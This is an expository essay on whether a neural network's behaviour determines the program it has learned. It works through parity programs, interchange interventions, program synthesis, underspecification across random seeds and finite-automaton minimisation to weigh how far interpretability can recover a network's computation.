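# Whether behaviour fixes the program a machine has learned, and what interpretability can recover

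## Behaviour, program and explanation

Machine learning produces a program without anyone writing it. Engineers choose an architecture, which for a neural network is a fixed pattern of simple, connected units. They supply example inputs paired with the outputs they want. An automatic process then adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the network's outputs match the examples closely enough. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights, and the process adjusts them based only on the network's outputs. This leaves open how the network gets from input to output, and whether its outputs are enough to work that out.

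Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's outputs by the computation its parts carry out. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of that computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, which is informal code written for people to read. This aim can be met only if the evidence can single out one specification. Singling one out is difficult for any machine that people can run but did not write, and a very small machine is enough to show most of the difficulty.

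### Three programs for one task

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Here are three ways to compute it for three bits.

The running exclusive-or holds a single bit, which starts at 0. At each step it replaces that bit with the exclusive-or of the bit and the next input bit, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. After the last step it prints the bit. The count adds up the ones as they arrive and prints the remainder after dividing the total by two. The table reads all three bits, then finds the matching row among eight and prints its entry, without doing any arithmetic.

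| Input | Exclusive-or held after each bit | Count held after each bit | Table entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 0 |
| 110 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 111 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |

In every row, the last exclusive-or, the remainder of the last count and the table entry are the same. Someone who sees only the answers therefore cannot tell which program is running, even after trying all eight three-bit strings.

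On the four-bit string 1011, the running exclusive-or prints 1, and so does the count, which reaches 3, but the table has no row for this string. If the table ignored the fourth bit, it would be right on the eight four-bit strings that end in 0 and wrong on the eight that end in 1. Giving every string its own row doubles the number of rows with each added bit, so twenty-bit strings need 1,048,576 rows. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* attributes this difference to the size of the steps, because an algorithm combines steps that each use only a few inputs, while a step that could use every input at once would just be a lookup table. Each update of the running exclusive-or uses two bits, however long the string is.

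Trying longer strings still tests a program only from the outside. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends such tests, which examine edge cases and patterns of failure for signs of a particular algorithm, and argues that the usual contrast between "behavioural" and "mechanistic" methods is misleading. The parity programs partly support this view. Longer strings expose the table, but no string can distinguish the running exclusive-or from the count unless the count outgrows its storage.

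### Function, program, weights, circuit

A function pairs every input in a stated domain with an output. Systems are functionally equivalent on a domain if they compute the same function there. The programs above are functionally equivalent over three-bit strings but not over four-bit strings. A system's behaviour is the outputs it gives to inputs, as observed without looking inside it.

A program is a definite procedure that computes a function, whether in code or in a network's weights. The table is therefore a program, though a wasteful one. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use a cash register to distinguish function from program, following the neuroscientist David Marr. The register's function is addition. Its program is the way it adds, which might use binary or decimal; in decimal, it starts with the least significant digits and carries. What it is made of, gears or silicon, is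 separate from both. The parity programs compute the same function by different procedures.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. The weights are like the binary, the form of the program that a processor executes and that people can barely read. The architecture is like the processor, and the activations, the values the units take while the network handles an input, are like the contents of memory. A binary omits the names of the variables, and a reverse engineer has to work out which stretches of memory belong together and what they represent. Someone who has the weights therefore has the program in one sense, but may still not understand how it works.

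A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. An explanation adds an algorithm that a person can follow and a statement of which internal states stand for the algorithm's variables. For example, if a circuit consists of two units and the connections between them, an explanation might begin with the statement that the two units hold the parity of the bits so far.

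Suppose a learner has seen seven of the eight rows. Two functions fit, one for each possible answer in the missing row, and the learner will give some answer when the eighth string arrives. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis among those that fit its data. Some bias is unavoidable because, as *Deep learning as program synthesis* points out, infinitely many programs could have produced any given set of observations. The classic proposal is a preference for short programs.

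### Querying, recording and intervening

An investigator can have three kinds of access to a system. Querying means choosing inputs and reading outputs. Recording means also reading internal states while the system runs. Intervening means changing an internal state partway through a run and watching what happens to the output.

Recording the stored values distinguishes the two parity programs, which querying cannot do. After two bits, the running exclusive-or holds 0 or 1, while the count holds 0, 1 or 2. The values at that point differ only when the input starts with 11, so the investigator has to choose such a string. In a neural network the states are also unlabelled, so the recording would show a pattern of activations rather than the numeral 2. But relabelling doesn't change the number of distinct states, which is two for the exclusive-or and three for the count.

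In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small noisy systems: a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and a chain, in which signals run only one way. If the investigator sets the input and reads the output two steps later, the probabilities are identical for both systems, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct system after about 17 trials.

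Recording has its own weakness, because a system may store something and never use it. Suppose the running exclusive-or had an extra variable that counted the ones, but no later step used it. A recording would show the values 0, 1 and 2, and a researcher would naturally but wrongly conclude that the program gets its answer by counting. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) make this objection to probes, which are small models trained to read information off a network's internal states. They construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. An intervention would show that the counter is unused, because overwriting it with any value would leave the output unchanged.

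### Swapping a stored state

The most important intervention for what follows is the interchange intervention. The investigator runs the system on one input, the base, and replaces an internal state with the one that another input, the donor, produces at the same point. The run then continues on the rest of the base.

In this example, the base is 101, the donor is any string that starts with 11, and the swap happens after two bits. Without the swap, both the running exclusive-or and the count print 0 for the base.

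- In the running exclusive-or, the base has produced a stored 1 and the donor a stored 0. After the swap the program holds 0, meets the final 1, and prints 1.
- In the count, the base has produced a stored 1 and the donor a stored 2. After the swap the program holds 2, the final 1 brings it to 3, and the remainder is 1.

The swap changes both answers from 0 to 1. There are four possible beginnings for the base, four for the donor and two final bits, which makes 32 cases, and the programs agree in all of them. If *c* is the stored count and *b* the final bit, then

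(*c* + *b*) mod 2 = (*c* mod 2) XOR *b*.

The donor's count affects the output only through its remainder, and the remainder is exactly what the running exclusive-or stores.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls the step from the counting program to the running exclusive-or a value merge, an operation that collapses several values of a variable into one. Merging 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 turns the count into the running exclusive-or. This is a case of causal abstraction, the relation in which interventions on a simple algorithm match corresponding interventions on a more detailed system. "It keeps a running exclusive-or" is therefore a true but coarser description of the counting program. The reverse does not hold, because a stored 0 in the running exclusive-or does not determine whether the count would have been 0 or 2.

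This swap reveals little for a second reason. The stored value is everything that either program carries forward, apart from its place in the string, which is the same for base and donor. After the swap, the program is therefore in the same state as if it had read 11 from the start, and it prints its ordinary answer to 111. Running the program on 111 would have given the same information. Even the table passes the test if it stores the first two bits until the third arrives, because it looks up 111 once both bits are replaced with the donor's.

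Interchange interventions are useful when they replace only the part of a system's state where an investigator suspects a particular variable is stored. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers and stores their sum at a certain location. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the donor input is (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, replacing the base's state at that location with the donor's should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location held only the first number, the result would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it had no effect on the output, the answer would remain 6. A single match is weak evidence, so the test requires a match for every choice of base and donor, which means a million pairs for digits from 0 to 9.

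He, Wu and colleagues apply the procedure to parity in trained recurrent networks with six hidden units. They run the network on three base bits and, separately, on three donor bits, set chosen units in the base run to their values from the donor run, and then continue with three more bits. The swap succeeds if the output is the parity of the donor bits and the final three. The nine bits have 512 possible combinations. Replacing all six units would again amount to querying the network on the donor bits followed by the final three, so the main question is whether replacing two or three units is enough.

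### The argument for irremovable opacity

Opacity is a stated person's or method's inability to know how a system produces its outputs. (*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes it from a second ignorance, about how the network came to learn what it did.) A pessimist can argue that for trained networks some of it will never go away:

1. Examples do not fix the function.
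2. The function does not fix the program.
3. The tests that interpretability researchers use admit several explanations of one set of weights.
4. What no available evidence settles stays opaque.

Therefore, the argument concludes, how a trained network works is in part irremovably opaque.

Premises 1 to 3 each assert underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses. The opposite is identifiability, where a stated kind of evidence fits only one hypothesis, ignoring a list of harmless differences such as relabelling. The missing eighth row illustrates premise 1, and the running exclusive-or and the count illustrate premise 2. Neither premise is much disputed. Williams and colleagues describe the idea behind premise 2, that many algorithms can solve one task, as a common motivation for mechanistic interpretability.

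They can do so because they have the weights, which is why the first two premises do not yield the conclusion. Premise 1 is about someone who has only examples, but an investigator with the weights can run the network on any input in doubt instead of extrapolating. Premise 2 is about someone who has only the function, whereas the weights are already a program, in the sense of Olah's binary. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say that there is an obvious sense in which researchers know all the low-level causal facts about a network, and that they can measure and manipulate its smallest variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. For a customer who can only send queries to a company's model, premises 1, 2 and 4 do establish opacity. That opacity would end, or at least change in character, if the company handed over the weights.

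The case against the investigator who has the weights therefore rests on premise 3, and there is evidence for that premise. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions such as parity, keeping them small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced the behaviour of one network, one circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally distinct but interchangeable circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative circuits are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and rarer when it is confident.

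Even so, premise 3 falls well short of supporting "irremovably", because it covers only tests in present use. The parity programs pass the same 32 swaps, but a single recording tells them apart, so a tie under one test is weak evidence of a tie under all of them. It also matters whether the surviving explanations are incompatible. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They compare it to an organism, which biologists study at the level of organs, cells or molecules without having to decide which level is the real one. If two explanations differ only in level of detail, an investigator can accept both without missing anything. For example, "it counts the ones" and "it keeps a running exclusive-or" differ only in this way when both describe the counting program. The pessimist needs explanations that contradict each other and that no further recording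 or intervention could separate.

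## From examples to a function

In programming by example, a user supplies a few inputs and their intended outputs, and software searches for a program that produces those outputs from those inputs. This is the simplest case of the pessimist's first premise, that examples do not fix the function. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, illustrates the problem with the single pair factorial(6) = 720. A user might give this pair to mean the factorial function, but multiplying the input by 120 also turns 6 into 720, as do an enormous number of other functions.

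Besides the examples, such a system needs a language of permitted programs and a way of searching it. One kind of search builds programs one after another, from small pieces upward or from an outline downward, and runs each on the examples. Another kind keeps a compact description of every program that still fits the examples. Solar-Lezama compares the first to solving 4*n* = 28 by trying values until 7 works, and the second to dividing 28 by 4. Either search can find a program that matches the examples, but Solar-Lezama treats knowing whether it is the program the user wanted as a separate challenge.

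### Counting what the examples leave open

The version space is the set of hypotheses consistent with the data. If the hypotheses are all the functions from three bits to one bit, and the learner has seen five of the eight rows of the truth table, each of the three missing rows could hold 0 or 1. The version space therefore contains 2³ = 8 functions. With ten bits, the table has 1,024 rows. After the learner has seen 100 of them, 924 are missing and the version space contains 2⁹²⁴ functions, a number with 279 digits.

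For any missing row, half of these functions print 0 and the other half print 1. The examples therefore don't help a learner without an inductive bias predict that row.

A restricted language creates a bias by excluding most functions. Suppose it permits only programs that take the exclusive-or of some chosen set of input bits. Parity is one, and the program that uses no bits and always prints 0 is another. Three bits allow eight such programs, and any two of them agree on exactly four of the eight rows, so the outputs on any five rows fit at most one program. Ten bits allow 1,024 programs. Any 100 different strings include at least seven where none is an exclusive-or of any of the others, and the output on each of those seven halves the number of programs that fit, leaving at most 1,024 / 2⁷ = 8. Ten strings, each with a single 1 in a different place, are enough to leave exactly one program.

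The only program that fits the examples can still be wrong. Suppose the user wants the function that prints 1 only when all three bits are 1, and shows the rows 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100, which all have output 0. The only program in the language that fits these rows always prints 0, so it fails on 111. It is the only fit because the language doesn't contain the function the user wants. If the user had also shown 111, no program would have fitted, and the user would have known that something was wrong.

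Solar-Lezama works through a more practical language for lists, which includes sorting, joining, cutting out a sub-list and recursion. The example turns the list 1, 2, ..., 8 into 8, 7, ..., 1. Infinitely many programs fit this example in a general-purpose language, while in the small language the shortest program that fits is the correct one for reversing a list. But a longer program in the small language also fits. It runs the same recursion on a sorted copy of the list, which puts the list in descending order. Given 3, 1, 2, it returns 3, 2, 1, whereas reversal returns 2, 1, 3. Reversal is chosen only because its program is shorter. Solar-Lezama says that even with a carefully designed language, the programs that fit still have to be ranked.

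### Choosing among the programs that fit

Suppose a user wants to extract the surnames from a column of names. The user types the first two surnames, and at least two different programs fit both examples.

| Input | Text after the first space | Text after the last space |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace | Lovelace | Lovelace |
| Alan Turing | Turing | Turing |
| John von Neumann | von Neumann | Neumann |

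Ten thousand more two-word names wouldn't rule out either program. The programs give different outputs for the third name, but which output is right depends on how the user wants to treat "von".

One standard remedy is to rank the candidates and return the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. The ranking may favour short programs, or it may come from training. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, by Chaudhuri, describes RobustFill, a system in which a neural network learns which programs are likely given the examples. If the intended program is in the language and ranked *k*-th, and the user corrects every wrong output with a new example, the system makes at most *k* − 1 wrong guesses, because each correction permanently rules out the current guess. But the user has to notice the errors, which is hard in a column of 5,000 names, and the procedure doesn't show when the wrong guesses have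 ended. Learning theorists study this limitation as learning in the limit.

The other remedy is to ask the user about a distinguishing input, which is one on which two surviving programs give different outputs. The system could show the user "John von Neumann" and ask for the surname. The answer "Neumann" would rule out "take the text after the first space", which prints "von Neumann", and "take the second word", which prints "von". It would not rule out "take the last word, unless it is Jr., in which case take the word before it". The system will ask about "Sammy Davis Jr." only if that program is in its language and its search has found it.

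If the language contains the intended program, the user answers correctly, and the system keeps asking questions until the remaining programs agree on every input, those programs all compute the intended function. The number of questions needed depends on the language. For the exclusive-or programs on ten bits, ten questions are enough. For unrestricted functions on ten bits, each answer also halves the version space, but after 100 examples the system still needs 924 answers, so the user has to supply the rest of the table. No question can separate programs that compute the same function, such as the running exclusive-or and the count.

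A system can also look for disagreement without involving the user. AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions that Chaudhuri describes, uses a neural network to generate test inputs, groups the candidate programs whose outputs match on them, and keeps one program from each group. This reveals an ambiguity only if the candidates interpret the task in different ways, and often they don't. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) sampled ten programs per task from language models. All ten behaved alike on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks with incomplete descriptions from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, so agreement among the samples doesn't show that a description was clear. The models also often missed the intended reading, though less so on two other benchmarks whose descriptions include example inputs and outputs.

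### Equal scores, different functions

A neural network rarely fits all its data exactly, and its designers may not want it to, since some of the data may be mislabelled. For such a network, the counterpart of the version space is the Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as the models whose error on a test set is within a tolerance ε of a reference model's, where ε depends on the application. Models in the set can still disagree often. For example, two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 90% of the time differ on 20% of cases if they never err on the same one.

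Measured disagreement can be larger than that. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports ambiguity of up to about 50% among models of similar accuracy, where ambiguity is roughly the share of cases on which models in the set conflict. It also finds that a larger set does not necessarily have more ambiguity. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that small but varied sets of models came close to the ambiguity of a set of roughly 2 million. The 279-digit count above is therefore a poor measure of the practical problem, which depends on how far the surviving functions disagree on the inputs that will actually arrive. A few well-chosen functions may be enough to estimate that disagreement.

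In machine learning, this problem is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) defines a training pipeline as underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong performance on held-out data from the training domain. D'Amour and colleagues retrained models, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the initial weights. They then compared the copies on ordinary test data and on stress tests, whose inputs depart from the training conditions in some chosen way. In one experiment, 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary images but differed more on corrupted ones. They also gave examples from medical imaging, language processing, genomics and the prediction of clinical risk from health records.

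Some of the 50 copies do worse than others under new conditions because the examples fit more than one function, and the seed determined which one each copy learned. Gaps in the training data, the usual explanation for such failures, could explain why all the copies do worse, but not the differences between them, since they all had the same data.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, applied the same design to 278 small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They trained the networks on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned (further trained) each network on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the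 Americas or all outside them. The test questions combined cities from both groups. The fine-tuning examples did not determine the answers to these questions, although the cities' locations do.

The 278 networks finished their first round of training with losses (the error that training reduces) within 5% of one another, but their best accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Median accuracy on new unmixed questions was 0.89, and networks that failed on mixed questions did as well on these as networks that succeeded. Only 15 networks reached 0.30 on mixed questions, and 2 of those were among the 27 with the lowest loss, about as many as a random draw would give. The sevenfold range in accuracy shows how little a developer can learn from the scores normally available, though it is not an estimate for a large language model, because these are tiny networks in an artificial world.

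Large models can also switch between functions during a single training run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave partly trained language models prompts whose examples fit two rules equally well. One prompt listed 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, then asked for 68 − 60. A model that does the arithmetic answers 8, while one that continues the sequence 1, 2, 3 answers 4. OLMo3-32B, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, scored 81% on this kind of question after 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its performance on common benchmarks stayed stable over the same period.

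Wen and colleagues describe these changes as hops between "parrot-like" and "intelligence-like" computation. Their results don't support so broad a claim, because a version of the model that followed the shallow pattern on one dataset often did not do so on another. It is still striking that the same three examples led to different rules at nearby points in training, and that the usual measures did not detect the change.

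The problem seems to be smaller in larger models. In Wen and colleagues' tests, larger models followed the intended rule more often, though they showed the same instability on harder tasks. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The larger models' predictions converged again late in training, but the smaller models' never did. Predictions converged sooner and more reliably for frequent tokens than for rare ones, as one would expect if models differ most where they have seen the fewest examples.

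A developer can use a stress test as the spreadsheet user uses "John von Neumann", to separate candidates that otherwise look equal, and then keep the best. Whether that candidate still does well on new test data depends on the dataset. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a proof guarantees that no small change to an image alters a classifier's answer. For classifiers of handwritten digits, the scores of different seeds on one test set correlated at 96.6% or more with their scores on another. For the Mars Frost dataset the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, so the best seed on one test set could easily be ordinary on another. Differences between seeds also make it harder to show that one method beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how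 much these differences raise the evidence needed for such a claim in medical imaging.

### Programs fitted to a black box

An investigator can also apply programming by example to a trained network, with the network instead of a user supplying the outputs. The investigator picks inputs, records the network's outputs and searches for readable code that reproduces them, called a surrogate program. Distinguishing inputs, on which candidate programs disagree, are especially useful here because the investigator can run the network on any of them, and its output is correct by definition.

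Tey and Jiang, in *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, trained language models to write surrogates and tested them first on eleven hidden programs whose code was known. One model received example pairs, and its code reproduced 91% of new cases on average. A second model had to choose its own test inputs over at most five rounds, and training raised its average from 28% to 61%. They take the gap between 91% and 61% as a measure of how hard it is to choose informative inputs, but they built the two systems on different language models, which may account for part of the gap.

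The hardest program turned marks into letter grades. The surrogates tended to have the right structure but the wrong thresholds, for example putting the boundary between A and B at 90 instead of 93. If marks are whole numbers from 0 to 100, those two boundaries give different grades for only three of the 101 possible marks, and a random test will usually miss them.

Tey and Jiang then fitted code to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. They gave the model the cost, size and distance to school of various houses and asked whether to buy. The fitted code returns yes if the cost is below 150,000, the size above 1,000 square feet and the distance above 0.2, and it matched 87% of the model's answers to new queries. That figure should be compared with a baseline, because if the model answered no 80% of the time, a program that always printed "no" would match 80% of its answers. When the model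 was asked to pick its favourite of two numbers, the program "return the second number" matched 72% of its answers. The remaining 28% could come from a rule the program lacks or from randomness in the model.

A surrogate program may not describe the network's insides, though researchers can easily read it that way. In *Using Program Induction to Interpret Transition System Dynamics*, Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2017) recorded a neural network playing one game of Pong and searched for short programs that moved the paddle in the same way. One of the three best programs moves the paddle towards the ball in proportion to the vertical distance between them. The top-ranked program gives the paddle's own position slightly more weight, which damps the motion. Penkov and Ramamoorthy concluded that the network had evidently learned the dynamics of controlling the paddle. But their search could only add,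 subtract and scale quantities, using the ball and paddle positions they had supplied. Such a search would produce a controller of this sort for almost any competent player. The program also failed to match the network's play, averaging 11.1 points over 100 games against 18.9 for a well-trained network. They attribute the shortfall to information missing from the supplied positions.

Even a surrogate that matched the box on every possible input would show only which function the box computes. If the box keeps a running exclusive-or, a search over Python programs could well return `sum(bits) % 2`, which is the counting program and does not describe how the box works.

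Copying a network's outputs may also fail to copy how it responds to further training. Yang and Park trained two poor networks to imitate one of their three best, the teacher, on ordinary text from the first round of training. When the poor networks imitated the teacher's internal states, and kept doing so during fine-tuning, their accuracy on mixed questions rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When they imitated its outputs instead, accuracy stayed at about 0.07. But the networks that imitated outputs matched the teacher's most likely next token only 83% to 84% of the time, up from 81%, so we don't know how a perfect copy would have done.

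For many purposes, knowing the function is enough. An auditor who wants to know whether a model's advice on houses depends on the distance to a school can use a surrogate that predicts the advice well, provided the tests include houses close to each threshold. Tey and Jiang claim only that their programs are accurate in this behavioural sense. They suggest that researchers with access to a model's internals treat a recovered program as a hypothesis and check whether the model implements it.

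## From a function to a program

The pessimist's second premise is that even knowing a function's output for every input doesn't fix the program that computes it. This premise holds in a very strong form for programs in a general-purpose language. For finite automata, a simpler kind of machine, the function does single out one program, but the machine being studied may run a different one.

### Infinitely many programs and no general test

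Every computable function has infinitely many programs. Computer scientists call this the padding lemma. To prove it, we can take any program for the function and add a line that never runs, for example after the final "stop". This gives a new program that computes the same function, and each further line we add this way gives another.

Removing padding would still leave many programs that compute the same function. One program sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, while another splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them, and neither is a padded copy of the other. There is also no algorithm that can recognise all padding. Suppose a program first simulates another program and then executes one last line. That line is padding if the simulated program never halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program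 halts.

Turing's result also rules out a general test of whether two programs compute the same function. Take any program P together with an input for it, and build a program Q that works as follows. Given a number *n*, Q runs P for *n* steps, then prints 1 if P has halted by then and 0 if it has not. Compare Q with a program that always prints 0. The two compute the same function exactly when P never halts, so an algorithm that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could also decide halting. Q itself always finishes, so the difficulty remains even when both of the programs under comparison always give an answer. (Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of a program's function that some programs have and others lack.)

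This limit applies to any single procedure meant to work for all pairs of programs, but people often prove that two particular programs are equivalent. For example, the running exclusive-or and the count agree at the start, and each new bit changes the stored exclusive-or and the remainder of the count in the same way, so they agree on strings of every length. On a finite domain, such as strings of twenty bits, an investigator can also try every input, provided both programs always halt.

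### What a finite automaton has to remember

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott (1959) preferred it to the Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, because a Turing machine has unlimited tape. A physical machine may have billions of states, but the number is finite. They described the automaton as a black box with a keyboard. The user types a string and presses an "end of question" button, and a light indicates yes or no. Inside, the automaton has a starting state, a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a list of the states that count as yes. The strings that get a yes make up the automaton's language. For parity, the language is the set of strings with an odd number of ones.

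The Myhill–Nerode theorem, named after John Myhill and Anil Nerode, gives the least that an automaton must remember about what it has read. Let *U* be a language. Two strings *x* and *y* are equivalent for *U* if no continuation separates them:

*x* ≡ *y* when, for every string *z*, *xz* is in *U* exactly if *yz* is in *U*.

For parity, 01 and 100 are equivalent, because each contains a single 1 and any continuation affects both in the same way. 0 and 1 are not equivalent, since the empty continuation separates them. Every string falls into one of two classes, depending on whether it has an even or odd number of 1s. According to the theorem, some finite automaton recognises the language *U* if and only if the number of classes is finite. Rabin and Scott, crediting Nerode, add that this number is also the fewest states such an automaton can have.

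An automaton needs at least one state for each class. If two strings lead it to the same state, any continuation gives the same result for both, so no continuation separates them. Strings from different classes must therefore lead to different states. One state per class is also enough, because the classes themselves can serve as the states. The symbol *a* leads from the class of *x* to the class of *xa*. Any member of the class can stand for *x*, because adding the same symbol to equivalent strings gives equivalent strings.

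It also follows that the smallest automaton is unique. If an automaton has exactly as many states as there are classes, each class has one state. The symbol *a* must then lead from the state for *x* to the state for *xa*, which fixes the whole table. Only the names of the states can differ, and renaming them affects behaviour no more than swapping two hidden units of a neural network along with their connections. In a general-purpose language, even the shortest program may not be unique. For example, `x+1` and `1+x` are equally short.

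This result is limited to finite automata, which are less powerful than general programs. Rabin and Scott show that no finite automaton accepts exactly the strings that consist of some number of zeros, a single 1, and then the same number of zeros. Each number of opening zeros needs its own class, because only one continuation of the form "1 and then *n* zeros" completes it correctly. A program with an unbounded counter recognises these strings easily.

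### Merging four states into two

The counting program from the parity example needs unlimited storage if its input can be any length. A version that counts only up to 3 and then returns to 0 is a finite automaton with four states, A, B, C and D, for counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3. It starts in A.

| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | 0 |
| B | B | C | 1 |
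| C | C | D | 0 |
| D | D | A | 1 |

The standard way to shrink such a machine begins by deleting any state that no input can reach, but there are none here.

1. Group the states by their answers. A and C print 0, and B and D print 1, so the groups are {A, C} and {B, D}.
2. Check whether any symbol sends two members of a group to different groups. On 0, every state stays where it is. On 1, A goes to B and C goes to D, which are in the same group. Also on 1, B goes to C and D goes to A, which again are in the same group.
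3. If a group had failed this check, it would have to be split and the check repeated. No group failed, so replace each group with a single state. {A, C} becomes Even and {B, D} becomes Odd.

The machine now computes the running exclusive-or of the bits it reads. It starts in Even, switches between Even and Odd whenever it reads a 1, and stays in the same state when it reads a 0.

How many states merge depends on the function. Suppose the same four-state machine printed 1 only in state A, so that it tested whether the number of ones is a multiple of four. The first grouping would be {A} and {B, C, D}. When the machine reads a 1, D goes to A while B and C stay within their group, so D needs its own group. On the next check, C goes to D while B goes to C, so B and C need separate groups too. No states merge, so no machine with fewer states computes this function.

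The parity function determines the smallest machine that computes it, which has two states, but the machine someone actually built may be larger. Parity machines can have any number of states from two upwards, and they all give the same answer on every string. An investigator who recovers the two-state machine from a sealed box's answers may have a box that counts from 0 to 3 and then starts again.

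The two-state machine is still a true but coarse description of every parity machine that reads its input one bit at a time. Any such machine must be in a different state after an even number of ones than after an odd number, even if it has more than two states. An observer could therefore work out the parity from the machine's state, but the machine itself may never calculate it. The lookup table, for instance, can hold the first two bits without calculating their parity.

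The automaton also leaves out everything that happens between one symbol and the next. Rabin and Scott say that a machine may pass through several states before it is ready to read again, and that they keep only the last because they care about what the machine can do, not how it is built. So even a machine whose automaton has only two states may do a long calculation to get from one to the other, and the theorem does not determine what that calculation is.

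### Moore's experiments on sealed machines

In a 1956 paper, *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about a sealed machine by pressing its buttons and watching its output. The experimenter may not know the machine's table, or may know the table but not the state the machine started in.

If the table is unknown and there is no limit on the number of states, no finite experiment can identify even the function. Another machine, with enough extra states to count the presses, could give the same outputs throughout the experiment and different ones afterwards.

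A known limit on the number of states changes this. Rabin and Scott prove that if two automata with *m* and *n* states have different languages, they differ on some string shorter than *mn*. When the two run side by side, there are only *mn* possible pairs of states, so a string of *mn* or more symbols must reach some pair twice. Removing the symbols between those two points gives a shorter string that ends in the same pair. Equivalence is therefore decidable for automata, though not for programs in general.

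The merging procedure gives a better bound. Suppose we list the states of both machines together and group them by their answers. If the machines differ, this gives two groups, and each round that changes the grouping adds at least one more. There can be at most *m* + *n* groups, so some string of at most *m* + *n* − 2 symbols must separate the machines. For machines with up to ten states, that is at most 18 symbols. There are 524,287 strings of zeros and ones up to that length, so an experimenter who can restart the box before each one can determine its function, and with it the smallest machine that computes that function.

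Moore's best-known result concerns the starting state. He described a four-state machine whose table the experimenter knows. Its output is a light that stays on or off for as long as the machine is in a given state. With the states renamed, the table is this:

| State | Light | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | off | S | R |
| Q | off | P | R |
| R | off | S | S |
| S | on | Q | Q |

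For every pair of states, some experiment tells them apart. S differs from the others before the experimenter presses anything. Pressing 0 separates Q from both P and R, because the light comes on if the machine began in P or R, but not if it began in Q. Pressing 1 separates P from R, because the light comes on only if the machine began in R.

Suppose the machine is in P and the experimenter has only this one machine. The first press must be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the machine goes to S, as it would have from R, and nothing afterwards can show which of the two it came from. If it is 1, the machine goes to R, as it would have from Q. Either press destroys information the experimenter needs, so no experiment can establish that the machine began in P. Moore compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which measuring a particle's position disturbs its momentum.

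But the experimenter can still work out the machine's current state after a single press of 0, whatever the starting state was, by comparing the light before and after the press. With two copies in the same starting state, the experimenter can also identify that starting state by pressing 0 on one and 1 on the other. Anyone who holds a trained network's weights can make such copies freely, so the loss of information in Moore's example is no obstacle to studying that network.

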